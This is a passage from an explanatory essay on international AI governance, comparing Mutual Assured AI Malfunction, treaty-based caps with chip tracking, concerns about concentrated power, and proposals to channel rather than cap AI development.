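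In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Their proposed system, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, does not depend on a treaty. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, might physically attack data centres.

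Its advantage is that rivals do not need to trust each other or agree on terms. But a dangerous training run, unlike a nuclear attack, may look like ordinary business. A government could strike too early, or too late, after the rival had copied its model to other sites.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. They say either might take the risk if its rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. The threat is therefore most believable when the situation is most dangerous and leaders have the least time to check what is happening.

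Sabotage would also make verification harder. A country that expects attacks on its data centres will hide them, bury them or scatter its chips, and attackers could use a published list of sites to choose targets. A treaty still has to rely partly on such threats. MIRI's draft allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions fail, and doing so against a nuclear power would carry the same risk of war. But a treaty at least lets the two sides agree in advance on what counts as a breach and gives them other ways to respond.

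### Who would hold the power

Many critics of Plan A said tracking chips would create a surveillance state, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Few individuals own anything close to 16 H100s, so at first the rules would affect almost only companies and governments. MIRI's restrictions on research are more intrusive because officials would track particular scientists. The pressure to monitor smaller computers would also grow as efficiency improves.

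Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. That is a good reason for some public control over AI, but it doesn't show that an American and Chinese council would use its power well. Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in exchange for shared benefits but have little real say in them. Many countries without nuclear weapons already resent a similar division in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Plan A would have them give up a technology with far more civilian uses.

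### Capping AI or channelling it

A long halt would also delay the benefits of better AI, including medical treatments that would arrive too late for some patients. MIRI accepts this loss, though its proposal would let people keep using existing models and would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Plan A is meant to reduce the loss by letting development continue under the ceiling, and its supporters expect even this slower path to bring extraordinary economic growth. If AI soon proves less powerful than they expect, waiting would sacrifice fewer benefits, but there would also be less reason to wait.

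Some people would rather direct AI development than cap it. Governments could pay for defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, favour specialised systems over general ones, and let companies compete within those limits. The match and ozone agreements give this approach some support, since manufacturers accepted both more readily once they had substitutes to sell.

But companies want general models because one model can do many jobs, and specialised systems would provide only some of that value. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be easier to carry out than to stop, and that even good defences may arrive too late. Channelling also needs limits of its own, because a government can't keep companies to specialised systems unless it can detect when a company is training a general model. That would require much the same inspections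 as a cap.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a more modest approach that he calls "AI safety in parallel". It would not stop a race, but the two governments could begin it without first agreeing on who may inspect whose data centres. Funding better monitoring technology as well would make a cap easier to check if they later wanted one.
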